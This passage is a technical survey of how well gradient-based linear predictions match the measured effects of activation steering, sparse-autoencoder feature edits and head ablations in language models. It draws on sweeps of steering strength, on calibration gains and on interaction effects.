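Removing the curved part had a larger effect on generated text, improving the results in all 25 combinations tested. On one layer of Mistral, the score for positive sentiment rose from 0.67 to 0.97. A small, highly curved component can evidently have a large effect over a long text. Testing whether the cleaned vectors also follow their linear predictions more closely would require comparing each vector's slope at zero with its measured effect.

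### Turning a feature down

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured the error of first-order predictions for edits that multiply one sparse-autoencoder feature by 0.9, 0.5 or 0 (strengths of −0.1, −0.5 and −1). The predictions are for the changes in feature values at the next layer. The error is the length of the difference between the predicted and actual changes, divided by the length of the actual change. An exact prediction has an error of 0, and predicting no change gives an error of 1.

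For one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, the median error was 0.017 when Li reduced the feature by a tenth, 0.702 when Li halved it, and 0.739 when Li removed it. The main cause is the autoencoder's TopK rule, which keeps a fixed number of features, here the 16 with the highest scores, and sets all others to zero. A small change in scores can push one feature out of the top 16 and let another in, so both values jump. The gradient doesn't account for these jumps because it is calculated as if the same 16 features stay active.

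Removing a feature changed the selection at the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases across five public pairs of autoencoders. Scaling it by a factor of 0.9 did so in only 19 to 25 percent. The median error at 0.9 therefore describes a typical case in which the selection did not change, and does not reflect the larger errors in cases where it did.

Li's correction uses the gradient to predict every feature's score, then applies the top-16 rule to the predicted scores. This reduces the errors at the three edit sizes to 0.010, 0.042 and 0.121. Li proves that the corrected prediction would be exact if the layer between the two autoencoders responded linearly, so the remaining error comes from that layer's curvature. This error grows roughly in proportion to edit size, as the Taylor expansion predicts when the quadratic term is the main source of error.

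Autoencoders without a top-16 rule behave much more smoothly. With a ReLU rule, which keeps every feature with a positive score, the uncorrected errors were 0.003, 0.027 and 0.075. Even removing one feature completely is then close to linear, at least as far as the next layer. The correction for TopK autoencoders works less well for larger edits. When Li removed 16 features at once from the Pythia-70M pair, the corrected error was 0.670, slightly higher than the uncorrected 0.631.

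The correction improved predictions of the next layer's features but made predictions of the model's output worse. Li wrote the predicted feature values back into the model and measured the logit difference between a verb form that agrees with its subject and one that does not. The average error was 0.285 with the correction and 0.146 without it. Predicting no change gave an error of 0.237, which is the average size of the true effect, so the corrected prediction was less accurate than assuming no effect. The uncorrected prediction's average error was about 62 percent of the average effect.

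Li traces this to the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. When the selected features jump, the unreconstructed part changes in the opposite direction and cancels much of the jump, but the test leaves out this second change. The problem therefore affects forecasts that pass through an autoencoder, but not an ordinary gradient from the activation to the output.

The gradient method was also slower than exact testing here. For the 48 edits at one token position, the corrected gradient method took 10.3 milliseconds on an A100 GPU, while rerunning the layer for every edit took 2.93 milliseconds. Gradient methods usually save time by replacing many runs of the whole model, but these exact tests reran only one layer, which takes little time.

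### Scaling many neurons or modules

Steering often involves many small edits at once, and the gradient scores each one as if the others were absent. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues, 2026) selects individual neurons inside the outputs of attention heads. A neuron's first-order score is its gradient multiplied by the difference between its average activation on prompts with ten worked examples and its average on prompts with none.

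The researchers examined English-to-French translation in Llama 3.2 3B, using neurons from the 16 with the highest scores. Some of these neurons lowered the correct token's logit when pushed in the direction that was predicted to raise it, which is direct evidence that a predicted steering effect can have the wrong sign. However, the researchers had changed the gradient with special rules for attention, normalisation and activation functions to make it more stable, so the wrong signs may come from those rules as well as from the size of the edits.

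The scores were still useful for choosing a group of neurons. Editing the 64 top-scoring neurons, with one tuned strength for all of them, raised average accuracy across three models and two kinds of task (12 tasks in total) from 8 percent to 67 percent. Choosing the neurons with an ordinary gradient gave 64 percent. Repeatedly updating both the choice of neurons and their individual strengths gave 92 percent.

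The linear approximation accounts for only part of the gap between 67 and 92 percent, because the repeated method also tunes each neuron's strength separately and optimises a different objective. The gap narrowed to averages of 84 and 94 percent when the number of edited neurons was increased to the width of the residual stream, between 2,560 and 4,096. A larger set probably makes up for mistakes in ranking individual neurons.

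Stoehr and colleagues used learned multipliers for steering in 2024. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called SCALE to scale what fine-tuning has added to a model. A gate λ multiplies each module's fine-tuned contribution, separately for each token. Setting λ = 1 leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged, λ = 0 removes the contribution, and a negative λ reverses it. The equivalent scaling edit has α = λ − 1.

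The method trains the gates to reduce entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. A theorem in the paper shows that a small enough step improves task performance if reducing entropy and improving performance require roughly the same changes to the gates. The theorem does not cover large changes in a gate.

The paper's two-answer model shows why. Let m be the logit difference between the right and the wrong answer, p the probability of the right answer, and a the amount one gate adds to m per unit of λ. The slope of the entropy with respect to λ is −m·p(1 − p)·a. If m = λ, then a = 1, and at λ = 1 the right answer has probability 0.73 and the entropy has slope −0.197.

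| Gate λ | Probability of right answer | Predicted entropy change | Actual entropy change | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | −0.59 | −0.49 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.20 | −0.22 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

As the gate λ decreases from 1, entropy rises, peaks at λ = 0 and falls again. At λ = −1 entropy is back to its starting value, but the model now gives the wrong answer the higher probability. Lowering the gate further would reduce entropy below its starting value while making the wrong answer even more probable.

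SCALE recalculates the gradient throughout training, so it does not rely on a single slope. It scored 1.9 to 6.1 percentage points higher on mathematics than an alternative fine-tuning method, depending on the model. These results support using the gates to adjust a model, but they do not show how far one gradient could predict the effect of a large change.

### Error by edit size

The table brings the measurements together. Where a study gives no actual-to-linear ratio, the last column shows its closest measure of agreement or error.

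| Study | Model and location | Output measure | Edit size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive* | Eight models, residual stream | Next-token loss | α = 1 | Median of 92% of inputs outside the linear range |
| Same post, attribution patching | Three model families | Patching effect | α = 1 | Ratio of about 2.1 to 4.3 |
| Nettasinghe and Joseph | GPT-2-large, every layer | Final concept score | ±0.1 along a direction of length 1 | Rank correlation 0.99 to 1.00 across layers |
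| Billa | Five models, every layer | Target-token probability | One full difference of means | Rank correlation 0.86 to 0.91 across concepts, using a linear readout |
| Skifstad and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, each layer to the next | Next layer's activation | Differences between prompts | Jacobian similarity of up to about 0.8 |
| *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* | Three models, three layers each | Negative log-probability of a target token | α = 1 | Curvature differs 50- to 3,727-fold between directions |
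| Li, TopK autoencoders | Pythia-70M, layer 3 to 4 | Next layer's features | α = −0.1, −0.5, −1 | Error 0.017, 0.702, 0.739 |
| Li, ReLU autoencoders | Pythia-70M (deduplicated data), layer 3 to 4 | Next layer's features | α = −0.1, −0.5, −1 | Error 0.003, 0.027, 0.075 |
| Ernst and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, attention-head neurons | Correct token's logit | Multiples of the average activation difference | Wrong sign for some of the 16 top-scoring neurons |

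The edit sizes are on different scales. A strength of 1 means a full steering vector in one row and a change of one feature's value in another, and the vectors differ in length. Comparing the rows requires each edit's length as a fraction of the activation's length at that layer. In the benchmark of Cai and colleagues, that fraction was often between 0.5 and 2.5. For Billa's random nudges it was 0.01, which is 50 to 250 times smaller.

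This difference matters because the relative error grows with the length of the edit. Suppose the quadratic term causes all of the error, and the error is 1 percent of the linear prediction when the edit is one hundredth as long as the activation. The error would then be 50 percent at half the activation's length and 100 percent at the full length.

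## What full sweeps of steering strength show

A sweep plots the edited model's output at several steering strengths, so it can show where the response curve bends. The curves in published sweeps fall into five broad shapes.

| Shape | Response as strength grows | Actual-to-linear ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | Changes in proportion to strength | Stays near 1 |
| Delayed | Changes little at first, then more steeply | Rises above 1 |
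| Flattening | Changes quickly at first, then levels off | Falls towards 0 |
| Peaked | Rises to a maximum, then declines | Falls and can turn negative |
| Irregular | Rises and falls more than once | Follows no simple pattern |

The shape of the response curve depends on the range of strengths in the sweep. In the earlier two-token example, the probability follows an S-shaped curve. A sweep from 0 to 2 shows a delayed response. The curve is almost straight between 1 and 3 and almost flat beyond 5.

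### Straight responses to small edits

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) steered 14 models towards and away from five kinds of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They added a difference-of-means vector at the last token of each item in a moral questionnaire. They then measured the model's expected rating on a five-point scale, calculated from the probabilities of the rating tokens.

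The sweep used seven strengths: zero, and edits in both directions of 5, 10 and 20 percent of the activation's average length. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a straight line fitted the results for care, fairness and sanctity with R² above 0.97. The slopes varied widely across the five concerns. One unit of strength raised the care score by 0.239 but the authority score by only 0.041.

The researchers chose layers in a way that favours nearly linear responses. They tested every layer, kept those where the linear fit had an R² of at least 0.90, a p-value of at most 0.05 and a positive slope, and then picked the one with the steepest slope. At least one layer passed for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral concern. A user can therefore usually find a layer where the response is close to linear, but this result does not show how common such layers are.

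A curve can also bend noticeably and still have an R² of 0.90. Suppose the true curve is quadratic and the fitted line passes through the origin, as in the paper's formula. With these seven strengths, the fit would still pass if the ratio were about 0.63 at the largest positive edit and 1.37 at the largest negative one. At an R² of 0.97, the ratios could still be about 0.8 and 1.2.

Yu and colleagues stopped their sweep at 20 percent to avoid damaging the models. Within that range, accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked. At 40 percent, it fell by up to 5.2 points. Most of the residual-stream edits in Cai and colleagues' benchmark were far outside the sweep's range.

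### Delayed responses

A gradient at zero underestimates the effect of a large edit when the response starts slowly and then steepens, as with the earlier attention weight that started at 0.01. A user who ranked edits by this gradient could discard such an edit without testing it at a useful strength.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports what looks like a delayed response to steering with function vectors, which are made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts with worked examples of a task. The tasks were turning present-tense verbs into the past tense in Qwen and translating English into Spanish in Llama. The examples in each test prompt were paired with wrong answers, and the vector was meant to restore the correct behaviour.

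The researchers tested the same vector at a length they had tuned for a strong effect and at the length of the natural change, which is the distance between the model's activations on the scrambled and correct prompts. They measured how far each edit moved the log-probability difference between the right answer and an alternative. An effect of 1 equals the gain from replacing the activations at the edited layer and every later layer with their values on the correct prompt.

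| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of natural change | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Length of tuned vector | 210.80 | 20.22 |
| Tuned length divided by natural length | 77 | 26 |
| Effect at natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Effect at tuned length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Effect at tuned length if proportional | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Actual effect divided by proportional effect | 1.0 | 1.9 |

In the last two rows, the small edit's effect is used to estimate the local slope. In Qwen, the tuned vector was 77 times as long as the small edit and had about 78 times the effect, so the two measurements fit a straight line. The small edit did almost nothing because it was small, and a linear prediction for the tuned length would have been about right. In Llama, the tuned vector had nearly twice the effect that a linear prediction would give, which fits a delayed response.

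Two strengths are too few to establish the shape of either model's response. Llama's could have steepened gradually or jumped at some threshold. Qwen's could have started slowly, risen sharply, then flattened and landed on the line by coincidence. The small effects are also rounded averages over 64 prompts, so the ratios are approximate.

Shih and colleagues also replaced the activation at only the steered layer with its value on the correct prompt. This had almost no effect (0.014 in Qwen and −0.015 in Llama). A location can therefore seem unimportant under activation patching even though a much longer steering vector works well there.

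At the tuned length, the effect in Qwen was not specific to the function vector. Three other directions of the same length, all derived from the model's activations, had effects of 0.612 to 0.665, larger than the function vector's. A random direction had an effect of 0.175. In Llama, the comparison directions had effects between −0.316 and 0.085, so the direction mattered much more than in Qwen.

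### Flattening, and how much strength is needed

When a response levels off, its maximum effect and the strength needed to reach half of that effect describe it better than a single slope. Pinto (2026) argues in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* that researchers confuse these two quantities when they compare steering in different settings. Pinto steered six models towards or away from refusing requests, both in ordinary chat and in an agent setting, where the model uses tools to work through a task over several turns.

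The gain ratio, a common way to compare the settings, is the steering effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat at the same strength. The ratio can depend on that strength, so a ratio of 1.6 at one strength doesn't necessarily mean that the agent responds 1.6 times as strongly at others.

Suppose the effect of steering at strength α in chat is α²/(α² + 100), which reaches half its maximum at strength 10. Agent A has the same maximum effect but reaches half of it at strength 5, so its effect is α²/(α² + 25). Agent B reaches half its maximum at strength 10, as in chat, but its maximum is 1.6 times as large, so its effect is 1.6α²/(α² + 100).

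| Strength | Chat | Agent A | Gain ratio for A | Agent B | Gain ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 3.6 | 0.06 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 1.2 | 1.28 | 1.6 |
| 40 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.51 | 1.6 |

At strength 10 the two agents give the same result, so a test at that strength can't tell them apart, even though they need different adjustments. Agent A needs half the chat strength to match any chat effect, while no strength would bring the chat model to agent B's maximum. A gradient at strength 0 wouldn't help either, because all three curves have zero slope there.

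Pinto found that real gain ratios change in this way. In all five combinations of model and steering direction in the main comparison, the ratio was above 1 at some strengths and below 1 at others. In Llama-3.1-8B it ranged from 0.07 to 1.11, and in Qwen2.5-7B steered towards refusal it ranged from 0.84 to 10.05. So the same model could count as more or less responsive in the agent setting, depending on the steering strength.

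The study fitted an S-shaped curve to each sweep and compared the half-effect strengths in the agent setting with those in chat. Llama-3.1-8B needed about 21 percent more strength to reach half effect in the agent setting. Gemma-3-12B needed 38 percent less, OLMo-2-7B needed 31 percent less when steered away from refusal, and Qwen2.5-7B needed 37 or 64 percent less, depending on the steering direction. Llama at strength 9 and Qwen steered towards refusal at strength 53 had similar gain ratios, 1.00 and 1.04, although their half-effect strengths had moved in opposite directions.

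Differences in activation length can't explain this pattern. Activations were 9 to 14 percent shorter in the agent setting, which makes an edit of fixed length relatively larger. That should reduce the strength needed in every model, but Llama needed more.

The fitted plateaus differed by at most 0.013 between the chat and agent settings, but Pinto does not conclude that the maximum effect was the same in both. When steering removes refusals, the plateau is close to zero refusals however many there were at the start. In OLMo-2-7B the two plateaus were equal, but the achievable change differed by 0.178 because the settings had different starting points.

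Shifting the chat curve along the strength axis fit the agent results better than stretching it vertically in all five cases, and in four when the analysis left out the highest strengths. The curve's shape also changed in three of the five cases, so a shift doesn't fully explain the results. Only the Llama results suggest that some models need more strength as agents, and Llama's confidence interval included zero under a stricter rule for excluding high strengths. An automated research system ran the experiments under one author's direction, so an independent replication would be valuable.

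Pinto also tried to predict the change in half-effect strength from each model's measured sensitivity to steering. The predictor ranked the earlier models perfectly but predicted an increase for Gemma-3-12B, where the measured change was a large decrease.

### The steerability score

Some studies reduce a sweep to a single slope. As Pinto explains, Tan and colleagues run the model at strengths of −1.5, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and measure the average logit difference at each. They fit a least-squares line to the seven averages, and its slope is the steerability score. Let D(s) = F(s) − F(−s), the difference between adding and subtracting the vector at strength s. The score is then

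[1.5 D(1.5) + D(1) + 0.5 D(0.5)] / 7.

Unlike a gradient at zero, the score requires running the edited model and depends mostly on the largest edits. If the response is linear in steering strength, the pair at ±1.5 contributes 64 percent of the score and the pair at ±0.5 contributes 7 percent.

The two slopes can differ substantially when the response flattens. For example, tanh(α) has a local slope of 1 but a steerability score of 0.67, because it levels off at 1 and −1. At strength 1.5 the actual effect is 0.91, which is closer to the score's prediction of 1.01 than to the gradient's 1.5. At strength 0.5 the effect is 0.46, and the gradient's prediction of 0.50 is closer than the score's 0.34.

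A steerability score can still fail to show that a curve peaks. The earlier curve 2α − α² has a local slope of 2 and also a score of 2, because the quadratic term cancels in D(s), as it does in Nettasinghe and Joseph's measured gain. Both slopes predict a gain of 3 at strength 1.5, but the actual gain is 0.75, and the curve peaks at strength 1.

Pinto's objection to gain ratios also applies to ratios of steerability scores, since a lower score can result from either a smaller maximum effect or a need for more strength. It applies equally to ratios of gradients, which compare two settings only at vanishingly small strengths. The steerability score may still be adequate for comparing vectors within the range of strengths it covers. Pinto reports that Tan and colleagues tried other ranges and found the overall trends highly consistent. They also chose the logit difference partly because it responds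 almost linearly.

### Peaks and irregular curves

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain everyday topics while boosting a sparse-autoencoder feature unrelated to the question. The model sometimes drifted off topic, stopped with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right", and started its answer again. It corrected itself most often at an intermediate steering strength, but this is a peak in a behaviour that works against steering, not in how strongly the model expressed the boosted feature.

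The sweep covered ten boost levels, with about 226 responses at each. At the middle of the range, first attempts averaged 30 out of 100 for answering the question. Restarts were most common just below that level, in 2.7 percent of responses, and successful corrections peaked at 1.0 percent. Weaker boosts left little to correct, and stronger ones made the text break down into repetition.

These percentages correspond to about six restarts and two successful corrections, so the exact position of the peak is uncertain. The sweep also used the same boost for every feature, although some features need more than others. In another experiment, McKenzie and colleagues tuned the boost for each feature, and 7.4 percent of responses included a restart and 3.8 percent were successful corrections.

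Self-correction also shows why a gradient at the first generated token may not predict the effect on a whole response. The gradient covers only the next token, so it leaves out how the model later reacts to what has been written. In one example, the model began an explanation of probability by discussing body positions, then restarted and gave a mostly relevant answer while the boost stayed on. An unsteered model that continued an off-topic opening also corrected itself 7 to 13.5 percent of the time, so a large part of this behaviour is a reaction to the earlier text.

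Irregular curves make it hard to choose a strength. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of steering methods, reports that some methods' responses oscillate or rise and fall as strength grows, with isolated peaks. The benchmark tests each method at one strength. To choose it, the researchers average the probability of the wanted answer on each of several calibration datasets, then pick the strength that maximises a fixed quantile of those averages.

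The rule selects a strength in a stable region over an isolated peak only when several nearby strengths have similar scores. Suppose strengths 1, 2 and 3 score 0.74, 0.75 and 0.74, while strength 5 scores 0.80 between two neighbours at 0.60. The rule selects strength 5, even though a slightly different strength would do much worse. A more cautious rule would average each score with its neighbours' scores before choosing.

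The steering strength that works best on average across tasks can still worsen results on an individual task. On a hallucination task, two of the four methods lowered Llama-2-7B-Chat's average probability of the wanted answer from 0.59 to 0.36 at their chosen strengths.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) swept steering strength in both directions to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. The team used unit-length vectors for general roles such as Skeptic and Judge, with strengths up to 5,000 in Gemma 2 27B and 500 in Qwen 3 32B. They measured the log-probability of the answer that agrees with the user minus that of the other answer.

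For the three selected critical roles, the average reduction grew as strength increased to 2,000 in Gemma and 200 in Qwen. Over the full range of positive and negative strengths, the curves were not monotonic. Qwen's output broke down in some conditions at strengths of ±500, where one vector made the model repeat "the truth that is the truth".

The random vectors in this study provide direct evidence that the response is nonlinear. In Qwen, adding ten random vectors at strength 200 reduced the sycophancy measure by an average of 0.76, and subtracting them at the same strength reduced it by 1.10. If the response were linear, subtracting them would have raised the measure by 0.76. Some of the reduction from a chosen vector may therefore come from the size of the edit instead of its direction. In Gemma, adding random vectors reduced the measure by only 0.15.

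The sign of a useful edit can also differ between models. Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Gemma by adding vectors for the roles of Scientist and Contrarian, but in Qwen by subtracting them, so the role's name did not reliably indicate the sign. A gradient might have predicted the sign, but they tuned the strengths by testing.

### What sweeps leave out

Few sweeps report the local slope, so readers usually can't calculate actual-to-linear ratios from them. They can estimate the slope from the smallest positive and negative strengths, but these may already be too large to give an accurate estimate. In the sycophancy study, the smallest nonzero strength was a quarter of the strength that worked best for the critical roles.

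Ding and colleagues calculate the gradient of the logit difference between right and wrong answers on general tasks, average it over inputs, and take the absolute cosine similarity with the steering vector. This indicates whether steering might interfere with general ability, but it discards the sign and size needed to predict steering's effect.

Average curves can also hide prompts that respond in opposite ways. Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering can have a positive average effect while having no effect or the opposite effect on some inputs. Suppose each unit of strength raises the output by 0.1 on 60 prompts and lowers it by 0.1 on 40. The average is a straight line with a slope of 0.02, which has the wrong sign for 40 percent of the prompts. Separate gradients for each prompt would show these opposite responses.

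In a thesis, Braun found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences used to build the vector pointed in similar directions. Braun attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that a single direction represents poorly.

An average response can also change linearly with steering strength when no individual response does. Suppose each of 100 prompts switches abruptly from the wrong answer to the right one, at strengths spread evenly between 0 and 5. Average accuracy rises in a straight line, even though each prompt's accuracy is flat except for one jump. The straight lines that Yu and colleagues found are also averages over questionnaire items, so they do not show that the model's rating of each item changed linearly.

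Damage to the model can look like a successful edit. Qwen gave the sycophantic answer 84 percent of the time before steering. A broken model that chose at random between the two answers would give it 50 percent of the time, which would look like a reduction of 34 percentage points. Kelkar and colleagues flagged conditions whose rate collapsed to about 50 percent, but did not use this flag when choosing strengths. They tuned one vector to a strength of 500, where the text degenerated, and left that vector out of the main comparison.

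Scoring only coherent responses creates a different problem, because fewer responses are usable as strength grows. When Pinto steered OLMo-2-7B towards refusal in the agent setting, the measured effect rose to 0.995 at strength 30 and fell to −0.005 at strength 43. Only 23 percent of responses were coherent at strength 30, and only two of 200 were at strength 43, so the apparent decline is based on those two.

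The fitted curve put OLMo's half-effect strength at 37.1, beyond the measured peak, and implied that the agent needed 20.4 more units of strength than the chat model. The half-effect strengths read directly from the measured points implied that it needed 3.6 fewer units. Pinto excluded this case from the main conclusions. In the remaining combinations, the half-effect strength could be compared with the strength at which coherence had fallen by half in ten curves, and it was clearly lower in nine of them.

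## Calibrating the gradient with a few finite measurements

Sweeping the strength of every candidate edit takes a lot of computation. It takes less to run the edited model for a few of the candidates, compare the results with the linear predictions, and use the comparison to correct the predictions for the rest. The simplest correction is a calibration gain, a single number that multiplies every linear prediction at a given edit size.

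### Fitting a gain

Suppose the gradient predicts changes of 2, 4 and 6 for three edits, and running the edited model gives 1.5, 2.8 and 4.5. To find the gain with the smallest squared error, multiply each prediction by its measurement, add up the products, and divide by the sum of the squared predictions:

g = (2 × 1.5 + 4 × 2.8 + 6 × 4.5) / (2² + 4² + 6²) = 41.2 / 56 ≈ 0.74.

The corrected predictions are 1.47, 2.94 and 4.41, so the largest error falls from 1.5 to 0.14. For a fourth edit with a linear prediction of 5, the user would expect a change of about 3.7 without running the edited model.

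The gain is a weighted average of the three actual-to-linear ratios (0.75, 0.70 and 0.75), with weights proportional to the squared predictions. It therefore depends mostly on the edits with the largest predictions, and it is accurate for an untested edit only if that edit's ratio is similar.

Averaging can also hide errors. The earlier quadratic example has a ratio of 0.65 at strength 5 and 1.35 at strength −5. The best single gain for these two measurements is exactly 1, although each prediction is off by 35 percent. Fitting separate gains to predicted increases and decreases would reveal these errors.

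### An equation for finite tests

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, describes gradients, patches and combined edits with one equation. Let x₁, …, xₙ be the local slopes of n candidate edits. A test applies amounts a₁, …, aₙ of these edits together, at an overall strength α, and divides the measured change by α. The result is

y = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + w,

where w is everything the linear prediction misses. Several tests give several such equations, written together as y = Ax + w, with one row of A for each test.

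A user who has no gradient, for instance because the output is a judge's score, has to solve these equations to find x. This can take fewer tests than there are edits if only a few edits matter. In a small transformer with 32 possible edits, Erramilli used 12 combined tests to predict the effects of new combinations with an R² of 0.935, where 1 is exact and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. A user with a gradient already knows x, so finite tests are useful for learning about w.

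For a differentiable output, Erramilli proves that

|w| ≤ Kα/2 + τ/α + ν.

The first term, Kα/2, is the earlier error bound, Kα²/2, divided by α, where K bounds the curvature along the combined edit. τ bounds the errors that do not cancel between the edited and unedited runs, such as rounding errors. Dividing by a small α magnifies these errors. ν covers the remaining sampling error.

A strength that is too large or too small therefore gives a poor estimate of the slope. The best strength is √(2τ/K), which minimizes the sum of the first two terms. With K = 0.02 and τ = 0.01, the best strength is 1 and the sum is 0.020, compared with 0.101 at strengths 0.1 and 10. Erramilli did not estimate K or τ for any model, so nobody has tested this formula as a way to choose a strength.

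The best strength for calibration differs from the best strength for estimating a slope. Someone who plans to steer at strength 10 should test at strength 10, because the calibration has to correct the curvature error at that strength.

### How many corrections are needed

Erramilli defines the calibration dimension as the smallest number of fitted corrections needed to predict the effects of held-out edits (edits not used for fitting) to within a chosen tolerance. If the dimension is zero, the gradient's predictions are accurate enough without correction. If it is one, they need a single gain. A dimension of two could mean one gain for heads that promote the right answer and another for heads that suppress it.

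The researcher has to list the allowed corrections in advance and set a tolerance no smaller than the measurement noise. The dimension depends on those choices and on the edits, prompts and edit size, so it is not a fixed property of a model. Fitting r corrections requires at least r tests that give independent information, and more if the measurements are noisy. If no correction on the list brings the held-out error below the tolerance, further tests of the same kind won't help.

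Erramilli used 32 edits to test a single gain on the small transformer. Each edit acted at one layer and one token position. The transformer's training data came from two hidden Markov models, which generate tokens from a hidden state that changes randomly over time. The ideal belief about the hidden state is known exactly for this data. The transformer had learned to predict the tokens about as well as possible.

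Each test applied a combination of the edits at an overall size of 5 or 8. Erramilli paired each of three batches of 256 sequences with each of three sets of 128 combinations, giving nine cases. Each case used 72 combinations for fitting and 32 for the final evaluation. The last column of the table shows a sparse fit, which doesn't use the gradient and instead estimates the effects of a few important edits from the finite tests.

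| Edit size | Gradient alone | Gain from 8 tests | Gain from 16 tests | Gain from 72 tests | Sparse fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.943 | 0.951 | 0.957 | 0.963 | 0.965 |
| 8 | 0.818 | 0.948 | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

At size 8, saturation made the gradient's predictions too large, and multiplying them by a single fitted gain removed 78 percent of the squared error on held-out combinations. Fitting the gain on eight tests achieved most of this improvement, but at size 5, eight tests barely improved on the uncorrected gradient. A gain fitted at size 8 on two batches of sequences also worked on the third, with an average R² of 0.959 on held-out combinations.

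This setting favoured a single gain because, when Erramilli measured the 32 edits one at a time, four of them accounted for 98.4 percent of the sum of squared effects. One gain can correct the predictions well if those four edits have similar ratios of measured to predicted effect, even if the ratios for the other 28 vary widely.

Attention heads in pretrained models may be less uniform. In GPT-2, a gain near 1 would suit most heads but badly underestimate the effect of the one with a ratio of 4.4.

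### A gain leaves the order unchanged

Multiplying every prediction by the same positive number changes neither their order nor their signs. A calibration gain can therefore correct the size of the predicted effects, but it cannot repair a wrong ranking or a wrong sign. Fitting a gain to the four invented edits from the first section gives 0.63:

| Edit | Linear prediction | After calibration | Measured change |
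|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.26 | 1.3 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.76 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.13 | −0.1 |

The average error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, but the prediction for edit D still has the wrong sign. If edit B's measured change had been 1.5, B would have been the best edit. But the fitted gain would then be 0.80, and the calibrated predictions would be 1.60 for A and 0.96 for B, so a user would still choose A.

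Calibration leaves Kendall's τ, the ordinary correlation and the share of correctly predicted signs unchanged, so the improvement in R² on the hidden Markov data came entirely from better predictions of the size of each effect. A user who only needs to pick the best edit at a fixed strength doesn't need calibration, but it is useful when the size matters, for example in deciding whether the best edit will reach a target.

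Using a separate gain for each group of edits can change the ranking of edits from different groups, but not the ranking within a group. Suppose the gradient predicts an effect of 2.0 for A and 1.2 for B. If A's group has a gain of 0.5 and B's has a gain of 1.2, the calibrated predictions are 1.0 and 1.44, so B now ranks above A. Giving every edit its own gain could correct any ranking, but at a single strength on a single prompt, this requires measuring every edit, which makes the gradient unnecessary.

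Better predictions do not always lead to better choices, even when the correction can change the ranking of the candidates. *ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) compared ways of predicting the effect of removing parts of GPT-2 or Qwen2.5-7B. Predictors that accounted for interactions between pairs of components were more accurate on unseen interventions, but on GPT-2 they did not reliably lead to better choices of intervention.

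One possible reason is that the predictors estimate an intervention's average effect, while the effect may vary widely between prompts. Predictors trained directly on the loss from each action led to lower loss than predictors of the average effect that used the same information, by 18.5 percent on GPT-2 and 8.9 percent on Qwen.

### Effects that do not add up

A gain also fails when the effect of one edit depends on another. Suppose the output is xy, the product of two activations that both start at zero. Raising either one alone has no effect, so the gradient is zero and predicts no change, even after multiplying by a gain. But raising both by 1 raises the output by 1.

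Erramilli built an artificial system with 64 components to test this. Only two individual components and two pairwise interactions affected the output. One of the pairs had no effect unless both its components changed. With 256 tests at size 8, a fit that included pairs predicted held-out combinations almost perfectly. The gradient had an R² below 0.5, whether uncorrected, corrected with one gain or corrected with several.

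Including pairs adds 2,016 unknowns, but most of them were zero, so 64 combined tests were enough at size 5 and 72 at size 8. Combining the gradient with 12 to 24 Hessian-vector products also worked. But the system was exactly quadratic, so the curvature at zero described the pair effects at every strength. This is not guaranteed in real models.

Interactions of this kind occur in GPT-2. On the name-identification task, Erramilli removed attention heads by replacing their outputs with averages. Three main heads write the correct name to the output, and eight backup heads can do the same. On one prompt template, removing the main heads lowered the logit difference by 0.463, and removing the backups lowered it by 0.350. Removing both lowered it by 1.869, 2.3 times the sum of the separate effects, because the backups matter much more once the main heads are gone.

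Another pair of heads suppresses names that earlier heads have copied. Averaged over eight prompt formats, removing this pair raised the logit difference by 2.270, and removing the three main heads lowered it by 0.304. These effects sum to an increase of 1.966, but removing both groups together raised the logit difference by only 0.136, or 7 percent of that sum. With the main heads gone, there was little left to suppress. A single calibration gain cannot fit both this ratio of 0.07 and a ratio of 2.3.

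Erramilli then predicted the effects of 239 combinations of removed heads. The first model used a separate flexible curve for each group, based on how many of its heads were removed, and had an average error of 0.386 logits. Adding one term for the interaction between the main heads and the suppressing heads reduced the error to 0.259, and including all three interactions between groups reduced it to 0.236. The test shows that the groups' effects are not additive, but it used only one template and no gradients, so it does not show that the gradient mispredicts the effect of each head.

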